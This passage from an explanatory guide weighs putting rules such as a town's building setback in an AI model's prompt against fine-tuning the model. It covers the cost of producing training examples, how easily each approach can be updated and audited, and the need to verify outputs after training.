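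The formula leaves out the work of producing and checking training examples. Chehade and Zhu needed an optimisation program and a full simulator to make theirs. Bezalel and colleagues trained on a single graphics processor for up to four days, but first had to write a checking program for each task. Moving to a better model also means repeating much of the work, whereas the written corrections for the maze puzzles worked with several models. Some providers don't allow fine-tuning at all.

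Changes to the rule can matter more than the price of tokens. If Northfield raises its minimum setback from 3 metres to 4, someone can edit the stored note in a minute, but a model trained on the old figure needs retraining or a prompt that reliably overrides it.

### When to use feedback and when to train

A good first step in deciding whether to train is the run in which the prompt states the rule, described among the tests for learning. In the invented example, stating the 3-metre rule removed most of the violations, so the assistant had mostly lacked the rule, and the context was the right place to supply it. If violations had hardly fallen, training would have been worth trying.

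Putting rules in the prompt suits those that fit in a few sentences, differ between places or change over time. It also suits small projects and cases where an auditor needs to see which rule the assistant followed. Training is more attractive when the same task comes up thousands of times, the constraint is stable, and a verifier can produce hundreds of good examples. It also helps when nobody can put the pattern into words, or when the necessary examples would fill too much of the prompt.

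A builder can combine training with prompting by training the model to apply whatever figures the prompt contains. For site plans, the training data could cover many invented towns with setbacks from 1 to 6 metres, so memorising one number would not help. For the voltage assistant, it could cover many networks and include the line data in every prompt. The current regulation or network data would then stay in the prompt, where someone can update it.

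The builder also has to test what training wasn't meant to change. After training on setbacks, the assistant should still give correct answers about towns with different rules, explain how setbacks work in general, and state the rule it has just applied. A program still has to check each answer before anyone relies on it. Agarwal's trained models listed at least one banned ingredient for about one in ten new dishes. Chehade and Zhu check every switching plan after fine-tuning.
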